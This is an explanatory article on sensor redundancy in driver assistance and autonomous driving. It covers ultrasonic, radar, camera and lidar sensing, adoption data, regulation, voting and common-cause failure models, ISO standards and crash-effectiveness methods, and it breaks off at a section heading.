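# Sensor redundancy in driver assistance and what it implies for autonomous driving

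## Which sensors do driver-assistance features use, and how did they become common?

Driver assistance refers to car features that warn, brake or steer while a human driver remains responsible for driving. Examples include a buzzer that sounds as a reversing car nears a wall, a lamp that lights when another vehicle is in the driver's blind spot, and automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes when a collision appears imminent and the driver has not responded enough. All of these features depend on sensors. Over about four decades, carmakers have equipped ordinary cars with ultrasonic sensors, cameras, radar and, more rarely, lidar, which measures with laser light. Each kind of sensing is called a modality.

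A well-equipped modern car has several types of sensor, and people who argue about self-driving cars often cite this as practical proof that a driverless car should combine several types too. The argument relies on redundancy, which means having two or more sensors that can do the same task, so that the task can still be done if one fails. How far the history supports this argument depends partly on what carmakers added each sensor to do.

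### How each sensor measures

An ultrasonic sensor is a small disc in the bumper that sends out a short burst of sound, too high for people to hear, and picks up the echo. Multiplying the speed of sound by the echo time gives the length of the round trip, and half of that is the distance to the obstacle. Sound travels through air at about 343 metres per second, so an echo that arrives after 6 milliseconds has covered 343 × 0.006 ≈ 2.06 m, and the obstacle is about 1 m away. *A Short Range Detecting System by Ultrasonic Sensor* (Katayama and Ohta, 1989) attributes the sensor's suitability for measuring distance to the sound's short wavelength. But air absorbs high-pitched sound quickly, which limits the sensor to a few metres, and soft surfaces such as thick clothing return a weak echo.

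Radar uses the same echo principle with radio waves, which travel almost a million times faster. An echo from a car 150 m ahead returns after one microsecond. Most car radars transmit a wave whose frequency climbs steadily, rather than timing single pulses. The returning echo is therefore slightly lower in frequency than the wave being sent, and the difference gives the delay. Radar also measures speed directly, through the Doppler effect. Reflection from an approaching object raises the frequency by 2vf/c, where v is the closing speed, f the radar's frequency and c the speed of light. For a 77 GHz radar closing on a car at 10 metres per second, the shift is about 5,100 Hz, which electronics can detect easily.

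Direction is harder for radar to measure. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Keeping Cars from Crashing*, a 2001 survey of the first systems, the Mercedes radar switched among three overlapping beams that together spanned 12 degrees. At 150 m, each beam is at least 10 m wide, or nearly three motorway lanes. The processor can locate an object more precisely than that only by comparing the echoes in neighbouring beams.

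A camera records brightness and colour, and software must interpret the image. In the truck systems that Heavy Duty Trucking described, a camera on the windscreen films the lane markings, and image-recognition software works out where the truck lies between them. A single camera doesn't measure distance directly, so software estimates it from the apparent size of a familiar object or from the point where a car's tyres meet the road. Two cameras side by side give better estimates, because a near object shifts more between the two images than a far one. IEEE Spectrum described a two-camera prototype from the supplier Fujitsu Ten, with image sensors 20 cm apart, 640 pixels across and a 40-degree view. On those figures, a car 50 m ahead shifts by only about 3.5 pixels, and a matching error of one pixel would put it at 39 m or 70 m. Finer matching reduces the error, but the error still grows roughly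 with the square of the distance.

Lidar uses laser light instead of radar's radio waves. Drives Today's *1995 Mitsubishi Diamante* explains that it measures the time the reflection takes to return. Each nanosecond of delay corresponds to 15 cm of distance. Lidar supplies its own light, and because the beam stays narrow, it can measure an object's side-to-side position much more precisely than radar can.

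The sensors differ more in how well they handle bad weather than in their range. Fog droplets, which are around a hundredth of a millimetre across, scatter laser light because they are much larger than its wavelength, but they are so much smaller than the 4 mm waves of a 77 GHz radar that the waves pass almost undisturbed. IEEE Spectrum reported that radar kept a range of at least 150 m in fog or rain heavy enough to cut the driver's view to 10 m. Lidar performed poorly in rain and snow, and mud on the car could block it altogether. The ranges in the table are typical of production cars, but individual products differ a good deal.

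| Modality | Typical range | Strongest at | Darkness | Rain, snow and fog | Glare | Dirt and ice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound | 0.2 to 5 m | Distance to close obstacles | No effect | Fog matters little; heavy rain can add false echoes | No effect | Mud or ice on the disc blocks it |
| Radar | 150 m or more ahead; tens of metres from the rear corners | Distance and speed | No effect | Fog matters little; heavy rain shortens the range | No effect | Tolerates thin dirt; wet snow or ice can block it |
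| Camera | 100 to 200 m for vehicles ahead | Recognising objects, lane markings and signs | Depends on headlights and street lighting | Poor in fog and heavy rain or snow | Low sun or oncoming headlights can blind it | A dirty lens or windscreen blocks it |
| Lidar | 100 to 250 m | Exact position and shape | No effect | Droplets and snowflakes scatter the beam | Small effect; direct sun adds noise | Mud, dust or snow blocks it |

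### Which feature uses which sensor

Given these properties, the choice of sensor is obvious for most features. Parking involves measuring distances of a metre or two at walking pace, which suits cheap ultrasonic sensors. Following lane markings requires a camera because the markings are paint. Keeping a gap to the car ahead at motorway speed requires measuring distance and relative speed, the two things radar measures best.

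| Feature | What it does | Usual sensor | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking alert | Sounds as the car nears an obstacle | Ultrasonic sensors in the bumpers | Some cars use short-range radar |
| Rear camera | Shows the driver the area behind the car | Camera at the tail | – |
| Lane-departure warning | Alerts the driver when the car drifts over a lane marking | Camera behind the windscreen | – |
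| Blind-spot warning | Signals a vehicle alongside or just behind | Radar in the rear corners | Volvo's first system used cameras |
| Adaptive cruise control | Holds a set gap to the vehicle ahead | Forward radar | Early Mitsubishi, Toyota and Lexus systems used lidar; some cars use cameras alone |
| AEB | Brakes before an imminent collision | Forward radar, a windscreen camera, or both | A few early low-speed systems used lidar |

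Volvo's blind-spot system used cameras instead of radar. Volvo Cars' *2005 Volvo S60/V70/XC70* describes a digital camera on each door mirror that takes 25 pictures a second and covers a zone about 9.5 m long and 3 m wide on either side of the car. A vehicle overtaking at the greatest speed difference the system accepts, 70 km/h, crosses that zone in half a second, or about twelve pictures. According to Volvo, the camera has the same limits as the human eye, so in fog or flying snow the system stops working and a message informs the driver. Radar does not have this weakness, which is probably part of the reason it became the usual choice.

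### One feature at a time

On 26 January 1982, Toyota launched a new Corona in Japan with Back Sonar, which used ultrasound to detect obstacles behind the car and warned the driver with a lamp and a buzzer. Toyota (1982) presented it as the first such device fitted at the factory, and listed it alongside features such as heated seats and reclining rear seats. By 1989, Katayama and Ohta were extending the idea to the car's corners, citing "market demands".

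The rear camera followed around 1990. Drives Today's *First production-series car with a reverse camera 1990 Toyota Soarer Limited* identifies the Soarer as the first production car to have one, although General Motors had shown a Buick concept car with a rear-facing television camera in 1956. Toyota dropped the Soarer's camera in 1997. Nissan added coloured guidelines to the picture in its 2002 Primera to help drivers get into parking bays.

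Sources disagree about which car was the first to use forward sensing. Mitsubishi put lidar into its Debonair saloon as a simple distance warning in 1991, according to Verpraet (2018), in *The history of adaptive cruise control*, or in 1992, according to Drives Today. Its 1995 Diamante had lidar in the bumper and a small camera at the rear-view mirror. According to CAR magazine's *Look Ma, no hands!*, that system could ease off the accelerator or change down a gear but could not brake. It worked only up to 108 km/h and did badly in the wet, and Mitsubishi sold it only in Japan. IEEE Spectrum instead credited Toyota's laser-based Progres of May 1998 with the first adaptive cruise control, and WardsAuto credited the Mercedes S-Class, whose optional Distronic system used radar, with the first "smart" cruise control. The sources probably disagree because they define the technology differently,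 since IEEE Spectrum had in mind systems that apply the brakes.

Radar took more than two decades to go from road tests to production cars. Meinel (2014), in *Evolving automotive radar*, dates the first road tests of cars with 35 GHz radar to the early 1970s and Mercedes's 77 GHz Distronic to 1998. Eight years later, Mercedes combined the long-range radar with short-range radars in Distronic Plus.

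Engineers at the time disagreed about whether lidar or radar was right for cruise control, largely because of how each would affect drivers. Supporters of lidar argued that a warning system should not work far beyond what the driver can see, because drivers would otherwise go too fast in fog and crash when the system missed something. Supporters of radar replied that drivers need help most when visibility is poor. Lexus sold a lidar system that switched itself off when the wipers ran at a fast setting. Both sides assumed that a driver would be watching the road.

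Lane cameras appeared on trucks before cars. In June 2000 the Californian firm Iteris began supplying its camera-based lane-departure warning as an option on the Mercedes Actros, according to The Auto Channel's *Video-based Lane Departure Warning System Now Available to OEM Market* (2000). The American truck maker Freightliner introduced a lane camera the same year. *Big Rigs Watch the Road* reports that Freightliner already offered a collision warning for objects ahead and to the side. That system, made by Eaton Vorad, used radar. A Freightliner with both systems had two types of sensor, but neither could replace the other because the camera detected lane markings and the radar detected vehicles. WardsAuto later reported that Iteris and the supplier Valeo were preparing a version of the lane camera for passenger cars.

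Even early sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors into one estimate of the surroundings, served a single product. Fujitsu Ten combined its stereo camera with a radar for a cruise control that could follow traffic down to a standstill. The radar tracked the car ahead, while the camera measured the widths of objects so that the system could avoid braking for bridges and trees. The company planned to start production in 2004.

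Some researchers were already working on autonomy. IEEE Spectrum noted that research cars from Carnegie Mellon University and a Daimler-led programme had driven themselves for thousands of motorway kilometres, with a driver ready to take over. Press releases are also better evidence of how a company sold a feature than of what its engineers hoped for. But the equipment that reached customers came as separate options with separate purposes, and carmakers marketed adaptive cruise control as a "driver aid" rather than a safety device because they feared liability claims. Waldschmidt and Meinel's *Future trends and directions in radar concerning the application for autonomous driving* (2014) still judged it hardly possible to derive radar requirements from the needs of autonomous driving, and worked up from existing radars instead. The sensor set of a modern car grew in much the same way, by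 building on existing equipment.

### From option to standard equipment

The best US figures come from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers share data with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. PARTS's *Market Penetration of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS)* (2024) covers 98 million vehicles from nine manufacturers. The table gives the percentage of vehicles in each model year that had the feature.

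| Feature | 2015 | 2017 | 2019 | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEB | 4.0 | 25.3 | 56.3 | 80.0 | 94.0 |
| Lane-departure warning | 12.6 | 32.6 | 62.1 | 79.4 | 92.5 |
| Automatic high beam | 7.5 | 28.1 | 52.8 | 74.8 | 89.8 |
| Blind-spot warning | 25.1 | 38.2 | 55.2 | 66.2 | 73.3 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 4.7 | 22.0 | 46.4 | 59.5 | 68.2 |
| Steering and speed control together | 0.0 | 1.2 | 4.9 | 26.5 | 33.8 |

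Blind-spot warning was the most common of these features in 2015, but by 2023 it had fallen well behind, at 73% compared with just over 92% for lane-departure warning. PARTS credits a voluntary 2016 industry agreement for much of the rise of AEB. The agreement did not cover lane-departure warning, yet from model year 2020 onwards its share stayed within two percentage points of AEB's, and automatic high beam followed about four or five points behind. The most likely explanation is that these features share hardware. A windscreen camera fitted for emergency braking can also detect lane markings and oncoming headlights, so the extra features need little more than software, while blind-spot warning needs its own radars at the back of the car. If so, the features spread in a less piecemeal way than they were invented, but this gave one camera more tasks without adding a second sensor for any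 of them.

The figures leave out Tesla and all German carmakers, though the nine companies they cover account for about 80% of the US market. The 2023 data stop at the end of July. The manufacturers themselves decided which vehicles met each definition, and PARTS did not test how well the features worked, so a weak braking system counts the same as a good one.

Cars on the road are also far less likely than new cars to have driver-assistance features, because the average American passenger vehicle is 12.8 years old. The National Safety Council cites projections by the Highway Loss Data Institute, an insurance research body, that by 2029 78% of registered vehicles will have rear cameras, 68% will have rear parking sensors, 56% will have blind-spot monitoring and 54% will have lane-departure warning.

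### What the law requires

The United States made rear visibility compulsory first. In 2008 Congress passed a law named after Cameron Gulbransen, a two-year-old who died when a vehicle backed into him, and gave the Department of Transportation until 2011 to issue a standard. *How the rear visibility standard was won* recounts that the department missed the deadline, that safety advocates including the boy's father sued, and that the department issued the rule one day before an appeals court was due to hear the case. NHTSA (2014) required all new vehicles under 10,000 pounds (about 4,500 kg) to comply by May 2018. The car must display an area 10 feet by 20 feet directly behind it within two seconds of the driver selecting reverse, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *NHTSA Finalizes Rule Requiring New Vehicles to Possess Rear Visibility Technology*. The rule doesn't specify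 a technology, but in practice it requires a camera.

Before the law required AEB, twenty carmakers pledged in 2016 to fit it to at least 95% of their lighter vehicles by 2023, and to extend that to vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds by 2026. They have now done so, according to *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) from IIHS, the insurer-funded research institute that brokered the pledge with NHTSA. The pledge set a low standard, since a system qualified if it took 10 mph off the car's speed in one of two tests, at 12 and 25 mph, or 5 mph in both.

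Congress ordered a binding and stricter standard for automatic emergency braking in 2021, and NHTSA issued one in May 2024 with a deadline of September 2029. The carmakers' trade association challenged it in court, and the case has been on hold since February 2025 (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, 2026). On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed extending the deadline for large manufacturers to September 2031 (*Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*).

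The European Union has required more features at once, mainly through *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019). The European Commission set out the timetable in a July 2022 announcement, which the transport-technology association ERTICO republished. From that month, new vehicle types had to have reversing detection "with camera or sensors", and new types of car and van also needed lane keeping and automated braking. The same requirements have applied to all new vehicles since 7 July 2024. Since 7 July 2026, the braking systems of all new cars and vans have also had to detect pedestrians and cyclists, according to the European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026). Lawmakers on both sides of the Atlantic have regulated what a feature must achieve and let manufacturers choose the type of sensor, so a carmaker that can meet the requirement with one sensor has no legal reason to add another.

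### The SAE levels

Engineers and regulators classify these features on a scale from SAE International, an engineering standards body. Level 0 covers warnings and momentary interventions, including AEB, lane-departure warning and blind-spot warning. A Level 1 system continuously controls either steering or speed, as adaptive cruise control does. A Level 2 system controls both under constant human supervision, which is partial automation and corresponds to the last row of the adoption table. A Level 3 system does all the driving in certain conditions but needs a person ready to take over when alerted. A Level 4 system is driverless and needs no human fallback within its set conditions. A Level 5 system needs none in any conditions. The scale divides responsibility between person and machine but doesn't specify the number or kind of sensors for any level. Up to Level 2, the driver must catch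 whatever the sensors miss, which is why Lexus could let its only forward sensor switch off in heavy rain.

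## When is a second sensor a backup, and how much safety does it add?

If the Lexus had also carried a forward radar, its cruise control could have kept a gap to the car ahead after rain shut down the lidar. The radar would have added redundancy because it could take over the lidar's task. A rear camera couldn't have done this, though it would have added coverage, meaning the area and conditions in which a sensor can detect what matters. A second lidar would also add redundancy, since it could replace a broken one, but the same rain would stop both. Engineers therefore distinguish duplication from diversity, which is redundancy between sensors that work on different physical principles.

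### One car, zone by zone

Most cars have a mixture of coverage and redundancy, and the 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E is a well-documented example. After two fatal crashes in 2024, the US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), listed the car's sensors in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026). Six face outwards: one camera, one mid-range radar and four short-range radars. The list doesn't include ultrasonic parking sensors or the rear-view camera that US law in effect requires. The zone boundaries below are approximate because they are based on the sensors' positions, not on measured fields of view.

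| Zone | Sensors on the NTSB's list | Modalities |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead, in the car's own lane | Camera at the top of the windscreen; mid-range radar in the centre of the front bumper | Two |
| Front corners, inside the camera's view | Camera; a short-range radar in each corner | Two |
| Front corners, outside the camera's view | A short-range radar in each corner | One |
| Beside the doors | At most, the edges of the corner radars' beams | One at most |
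| Rear corners and the lanes next to them | A short-range radar in each corner | One |
| Directly behind | At most, the inner edges of the rear radars' beams | One at most, plus the rear-view camera for the driver |

Only the area in front of the car is covered by two sensor modalities. If a rear corner radar fails, no other sensor on the list covers the lane on that side, however many sensors the car has elsewhere.

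Even at the front of the car, the camera and radar back each other up only for some tasks. According to the NTSB, Ford's forward collision warning can sound on radar data alone if the object is moving, so the radar can back up the camera for that task. AEB relies on combined data from both, so losing either sensor removes part of the evidence it needs. Lane centring depends on the camera. For speed limits, the car uses road signs read by the camera and a stored map, and it follows the camera when they disagree. The map is a fairly complete backup, although it isn't a sensor.

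In 2020, Cassel and colleagues named this partial overlap "incomplete redundancy". *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) summarises the term as meaning that each sensor preserves a different part of the information a task requires. A radar and a camera may both detect a car 80 m ahead, but the radar measures its distance and speed while the camera identifies it as a car. If the camera fails, the radar still detects an object at 80 m, but the system has lost its best means of telling a car from a bridge. Fujitsu Ten added a camera to its cruise control to make that distinction. To assess redundancy, an engineer therefore has to ask which abilities remain after each kind of failure, rather than just count the sensors.

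Software can create redundancy that the hardware alone doesn't provide. *Redundant Perception and State Estimation for Reliable Autonomous Racing* (2018) notes that combining complementary sensors makes a driverless race car more accurate but doesn't protect it when one fails, since losing a camera could remove either depth or the ability to recognise objects. The team therefore wrote software that works out the position and colour of the landmarks along the track twice, once from lidar and once from the camera. This extended the overlap between the sensors to include colour, which might seem to require a camera.

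Software can also remove redundancy. *Near-field Perception for Low-Speed Vehicle Automation using Surround-view Fisheye Cameras* (2021) describes a neural network that estimates depth from an image, and a separate method that tracks the car's movement while mapping its surroundings. Each could serve as a check on the other. But if the second method starts from the network's depth estimate, the network is no longer its backup, because an error in that estimate carries over into the second method.

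### What the voting rule does

Suppose two sensors can each do the whole task, each misses 1% of real hazards, and their misses are independent, meaning that a miss by one doesn't change the chance that the other misses. The benefit of the second sensor then depends on the rule for braking. If either sensor can trigger the brakes, the car fails to respond only when both miss, which happens in 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01%, of cases. If both must agree, the car responds only when both detect the hazard, which happens in 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801, or 98.01%, of cases. The car then misses 1.99% of hazards, almost twice as many as with one sensor.

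False alarms follow the opposite pattern. If each sensor reports a non-existent hazard in 1% of harmless scenes, letting either one trigger the brakes raises false alarms to 1.99%, and requiring both to agree cuts them to 0.01%.

A third sensor can reduce both missed hazards and false alarms. Under two-of-three voting, the car brakes when at least two sensors report a hazard. It misses a hazard when exactly two sensors miss it, which can happen in three ways, or when all three do. The probability of a miss is therefore 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298, or about 0.03%. The probability of a false alarm is the same.

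| Rule | Misses per 10,000 hazards | False alarms per 10,000 harmless scenes |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 100 | 100 |
| Two sensors, either may trigger | 1 | 199 |
| Two sensors, both must agree | 199 | 1 |
| Three sensors, two must agree | 3 | 3 |

The table's two columns should be weighted differently because harmless scenes are far more common than hazards. If a car passes 10,000 harmless scenes for every real hazard, the either-may-trigger rule produces 199 needless braking events for each justified one. Drivers wouldn't tolerate that, and needless hard braking can itself cause a rear-end collision. So a carmaker with two sensors has a strong incentive to require both to agree before the car brakes. Ford's AEB is more complicated than a vote, but it requires high confidence from the combined camera and radar data, so it is closer to the table's third row than to its second. In such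 a design, the second sensor mostly prevents needless braking and may even increase the number of missed hazards.

Two-of-three voting becomes less reliable if one sensor dies and reports nothing, because the other two must then both detect the hazard. The miss rate rises from 0.03% to 1.99%, so a car with two working sensors would miss more hazards than a car designed with one. To avoid this, the system has to detect the failure and change its voting rule.

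### When misses share a cause

All these figures rely heavily on independence. A single cause that disables or misleads several sensors at once is a common-cause failure, and even a modest share of such failures changes the result. The simplest way to include them is the beta-factor model. It divides each sensor's miss probability p into a shared part, βp, in which both sensors miss together, and a separate part, (1 − β)p, in which they miss independently. If either sensor may trigger the brakes, then

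P(both miss) ≈ βp + [(1 − β)p]²

If p = 0.01 and a tenth of each sensor's misses have a shared cause (β = 0.1), the probability that both sensors miss is 0.001 + 0.009² ≈ 0.00108, or about 0.11%. That is about eleven times what it would be if the misses were independent. Adding the second sensor therefore cuts misses about ninefold instead of a hundredfold.

The shared part contributes more than nine-tenths of the remaining misses. A third sensor with the same weakness would therefore lower the miss rate only from 0.11% to 0.10%, while halving β would lower it to 0.06%. Once a system has two sensors, removing a shared weakness can reduce misses more than adding another sensor.

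The 10% is only an illustration, and real values are hard to obtain. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety method behind BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. The paper mentions the beta-factor model as an option but notes that such parameters are hard to estimate when failures are rare.

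A shared cause can also make misses more likely without disabling either sensor, since some hazards are harder for every sensor to detect. Suppose that nine hazards in ten are easy and each sensor misses 0.2% of them, while the remaining tenth are hard and each sensor misses 8.2%, for an average of 1%. If the sensors miss independently within each group, they both miss 0.9 × 0.002² + 0.1 × 0.082² = 0.00068 of all hazards, or about 0.07%. That is about seven times the 0.01% that the average would suggest, even though neither sensor is broken or affects the other.

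Two statistical models for sensor errors capture this difference. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk for assisted and automated driving*, attribute their use in this field to Berk and colleagues. The binomial model gives every sensor the same fixed miss probability and assumes independence. The chance that exactly k of n sensors miss is then

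P(k misses) = C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k sensors from n. The voting table above uses this model. The beta-binomial model lets the miss probability vary from one encounter to the next, which extends the easy-and-hard example to a continuous range of difficulty. If the average miss probability is μ and the correlation between two sensors' misses is ρ, then

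P(both miss) = μ² + ρμ(1 − μ)

When ρ is zero, this reduces to the independent result. With μ = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1, it gives 0.11%, the same as the beta-factor example. But the two models differ once there are three sensors. The beta-factor row below assumes that the shared cause affects all three.

| Model | Both of two sensors miss | All three miss | At least two of three miss |
|---|---|---|---|
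| Binomial (independent) | 0.01% | 0.0001% | 0.03% |
| Beta-factor, β = 0.1 | 0.11% | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Beta-binomial, ρ = 0.1 | 0.11% | 0.02% | 0.29% |

Measurements of sensor pairs can't determine which of the last two rows applies, but the estimate for two-of-three voting differs more than twofold between them. Under both models, voting performs much worse than the 0.03% calculated by assuming independence.

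### Where shared causes come from

Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, sort camera, lidar and radar faults into five groups by origin: hardware, environment, calibration, software, and combinations of these. They observe that methods for combining sensor data often assume that faults in different sensors are independent. They consider this assumption reasonable when, for example, low sun blinds a camera while the radar keeps measuring distance, but they think it can be wrong for calibration, software and combined faults.

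Calibration matters because a car uses each sensor's known position and angle to place all the measurements on one map of its surroundings. A knock or years of vibration can turn a sensor slightly. The sensor still appears to work normally, but the car puts its measurements in the wrong place on the map. An error of one degree shifts an object 100 m away by about 1.7 m, or half a lane.

Timing faults have a similar effect. A sensor's software can freeze an image, delay it or give it the wrong timestamp before the system combines data from different sensors. Possenti and colleagues released a toolkit that adds simulated faults to recorded data, including delays of 0.1 to 0.8 seconds for the camera and lidar. In a car travelling at 30 m/s, a camera image 0.8 seconds old shows a stopped car 24 m farther away than it is.

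Many of these faults begin in one sensor but defeat two because the system compares the sensors' data. If a misaligned camera places a stopped car in the next lane, the camera no longer confirms what the radar has detected. If the system brakes only when both sensors agree, that one fault is enough to prevent braking. An error in a clock or coordinate system that all the sensors use is worse, since it can corrupt the data from all of them, whatever rule the system uses to combine it.

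Combined faults are harder to recognise than single ones. A small crack in a camera lens may let in moisture, which then scatters light in changing patterns. A worn lidar scanner may produce shifting blind spots in fog. A monitor designed to catch single faults may overlook these effects because they can resemble ordinary clutter.

Sensor failures caused by weather are probably less independent than the low-sun example suggests. The same classification lists rain, snow, ice and dirt as problems for all three sensor types, though to different degrees. The classification is based on published studies and doesn't measure how often sensors fail together. The toolkit alters each sensor's data separately, and its severity settings aren't calibrated against real damaged sensors. Together they can help engineers look for shared causes, but they don't provide a value for β.

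Two sensors can also fail together because their software has to solve the same hard problem. Werling and colleagues give the example of radar and lidar both missing a stationary object. The sensors' hardware is diverse because they use different waves, but the software behind each can have difficulty separating a stationary object from its stationary background. These cases are the hard group in the earlier calculation. Werling and colleagues address this by estimating each sensor's performance separately for each scenario, so that good results with moving traffic don't hide poor results with stopped cars.

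Another of their worked examples concerns a car that has stopped partly in the lane ahead. The main shared factor was the automated car's own speed. Each sensor's software waits briefly before confirming an object, to avoid false alarms, and a faster car covers more road during the wait. Higher speed therefore shortened the detection distance of the camera, radar and lidar at the same time, and it also lengthened the braking distance. Removing the wait would have caused too many false alarms, and no extra sensor could have solved the problem. The solution was to limit how much faster the car may travel than the traffic in the next lane.

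### Can redundancy replace test driving?

Independence also affects how much testing a system needs. Betschinske and colleagues set out a formula from the standard ISO 21448 for the distance a system must drive without a single failure:

Required distance = −ln(α) / A

Here A is the highest acceptable failure rate, and α is the chance of passing a system that fails more often than that. With α at 5%, the distance is about 3/A. The same reasoning works for a count of hazards. A system allowed to miss one hazard in 100 million has to face about 300 million of them without a miss, which no company can arrange before putting a car on sale.

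Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance cameras, is the best-known advocate of testing redundant systems separately, which it argues takes far less driving than testing them together. It has proposed building one perception system that uses only cameras and another that uses only radar and lidar. As with the either-may-trigger rule, if the systems are independent and either can keep the car safe, each can miss one hazard in 10,000 and both will miss the same hazard only once in 100 million. Each system then has to face only about 30,000 hazards without a miss, instead of the roughly 300 million needed to test the combination.

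The reduction in test driving applies only to misses. If either system can trigger the brakes, their false alarms add up, so each has to meet the full false-alarm target by itself and needs the full amount of test driving to prove it.

BMW's version of the argument avoids this problem by using two-of-three voting. In an illustration by Werling and colleagues, three sensors face 1,000 pedestrians and miss 0, 1 and 2 of them. They estimate each sensor's miss probability as (misses + 1)/(trials + 2), so that zero misses doesn't imply zero probability. This gives about 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.3%. If the sensors are independent, the voting system misses about 1.1 pedestrians in 100,000. Testing the whole system as a single unit would take about 100,000 successful stops to support the same estimate, so redundancy cuts the testing a hundredfold.

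They assume independence only for a first analysis, because the short test that produces the saving is too short to check that assumption. Suppose a shared cause defeats two of the sensors in one encounter out of every 10,000. The true miss rate would then be about ten times the estimate, but a test of 1,000 encounters would have a 90% chance of containing no such case.

Mobileye's argument has the same problem. To reach one joint miss in 100 million, the radar-lidar system may miss no more than one in 10,000 of the hazards that the cameras miss. Showing this by counting would take about 30,000 camera misses. The cameras miss only one hazard in 10,000, so collecting that many misses would take about 300 million hazards, the amount of testing the argument was meant to avoid.

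Engineers therefore need evidence of independence from sources other than ordinary driving, such as provoking rare failures on a test track or tracing shared components through the design. The BMW framework also calls for training the software for radar, lidar and camera on separate datasets, so that a gap in one dataset doesn't affect all three. These steps make shared failures less likely, but they don't show that the remaining ones are rare enough.

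The experimental study *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) concludes that redundancy doesn't necessarily solve the testing problem, even when researchers train neural networks to behave independently or feed them data from different sensors. It shows that separate training and separate inputs don't guarantee independence. The study used simplified "toy" sensors, so its results don't measure how often a real camera and radar fail together.

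Betschinske and colleagues reach a similar judgement about the method in general. They accept that redundancy can reduce testing by a calculable amount, but only if engineers know the system's internal design in detail and account for shared failures. They add that a fully independent second channel is usually neither affordable nor desirable for a function as complex as AEB, so the method can be used only for parts of the system.

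A weaker form of the argument still holds. If each system misses one hazard in 10,000 and 1% of each system's misses have a shared cause, both systems will miss the same hazard about once in a million. That miss rate is a hundred times higher than the target, but a hundred times lower than that of either system alone.

### Broken sensors and working sensors that misperceive

Carmakers divide these problems between two international standards. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions in electrical or electronic parts, such as a chip failure or a program crash. It rates each safety requirement from A to D based on how serious the injuries could be, how often the situation occurs and how easily someone could control it. Level D requires the strictest development and testing.

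The standard lets engineers split a demanding requirement between two channels, so that two level B components can together satisfy a level D requirement. This can be cheaper than building one component to level D. The components must be sufficiently independent, and each must be able to fulfil the original requirement alone. Two separate circuits that can each cut the power to a motor would qualify.

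Sensors rarely meet the second condition. Werling and colleagues give the example of a requirement to detect a pedestrian within 50 m and locate them to within 1 m. No current perception system does this every time, so no single channel fulfils the requirement alone. As they read ISO 26262, incomplete redundancy doesn't lower the required rating, so each of BMW's three channels must keep the original one, even though a fault in any one channel couldn't by itself prevent the car from braking.

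ISO 26262 also assumes that the function is safe as specified, and only deals with departures from the specification. But a camera with no broken parts, running the intended software, can still miss a pedestrian in fog. ISO 21448 covers such hazards, which come from the limits of a working system, and requires engineers to search for the conditions that expose those limits. Possenti and colleagues place hardware, calibration and software faults mainly under ISO 26262 and environmental ones under ISO 21448, though a cracked lens that lets in moisture falls under both.

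ISO 21448 is more flexible about redundancy. Betschinske and colleagues explain that it allows engineers to set a separate test target for each channel if one correctly working channel is enough to keep the function safe. Engineers must first rule out shared failure modes, including identical weaknesses in perception. Werling and colleagues say the standard is still too vague about how to turn an acceptable risk for the whole car into a target for each component. They suggest that a revised standard could link the A-to-D ratings to numerical failure probabilities and set agreed assumptions for analysing how software faults and perception errors interact. Engineers could then calculate how much safety a partly independent sensor adds.

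## Have blind-spot, lane and parking features reduced crashes?

The calculations above start from assumed miss rates. Crash records let researchers compare cars on the road that have a feature with similar cars that don't.

### How the comparisons work

Researchers use police reports and insurance claims. Police reports describe how a crash happened, so researchers can limit their count to the crashes that a feature should prevent, such as a car hitting another while changing lanes. Insurance claims include many minor crashes that nobody reports to the police, but the data that insurers give the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), an affiliate of IIHS, don't include the type of crash. Because the features are often optional, researchers must also know which individual cars have them. Carmakers supply the identification numbers of cars that left the factory with a feature, and researchers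 look for those numbers in the crash or claims records.

Cars with a feature may differ from the rest in other ways too. They tend to be newer, and their owners may be more cautious or drive less. IIHS and HLDI calculate crashes or claims per insured vehicle year (one vehicle insured for one year) and adjust for factors such as the driver's age and sex. PARTS, the partnership between carmakers and NHTSA, uses a method called quasi-induced exposure, which needs no record of time or distance on the road. Besides the relevant crashes, it counts a control crash that the feature shouldn't affect, in this case being hit from behind by another vehicle. The more a group of cars is on the road, the more often other drivers run into the back of them, so the control crashes stand in for exposure:

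Effectiveness = 1 − (R₁ / C₁) / (R₀ / C₀)

R is the number of relevant crashes and C is the number of control crashes, with 1 marking cars with the feature and 0 marking cars without it.

PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) shows how much the estimate depends on adjusting for other differences. Cars with lane-departure warning, lane keeping and lane centring had 17,819 crashes in which they left the road and 131,119 control crashes, or 136 road-departure crashes per 1,000 control crashes. Cars with none of these features had 133,761 and 586,899, or 228 per 1,000. Under the formula, that is a 40% reduction. After PARTS adjusted for the car's age and type, the driver, the road, the weather and several other factors, the estimate was 4%.

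Almost all of the apparent benefit therefore came from other differences between the two groups. Published margins of error cover chance variation but not mistakes in adjusting for such differences, so a result of a few per cent is less certain than a narrow margin suggests.

### Early results for lane and blind-spot warnings

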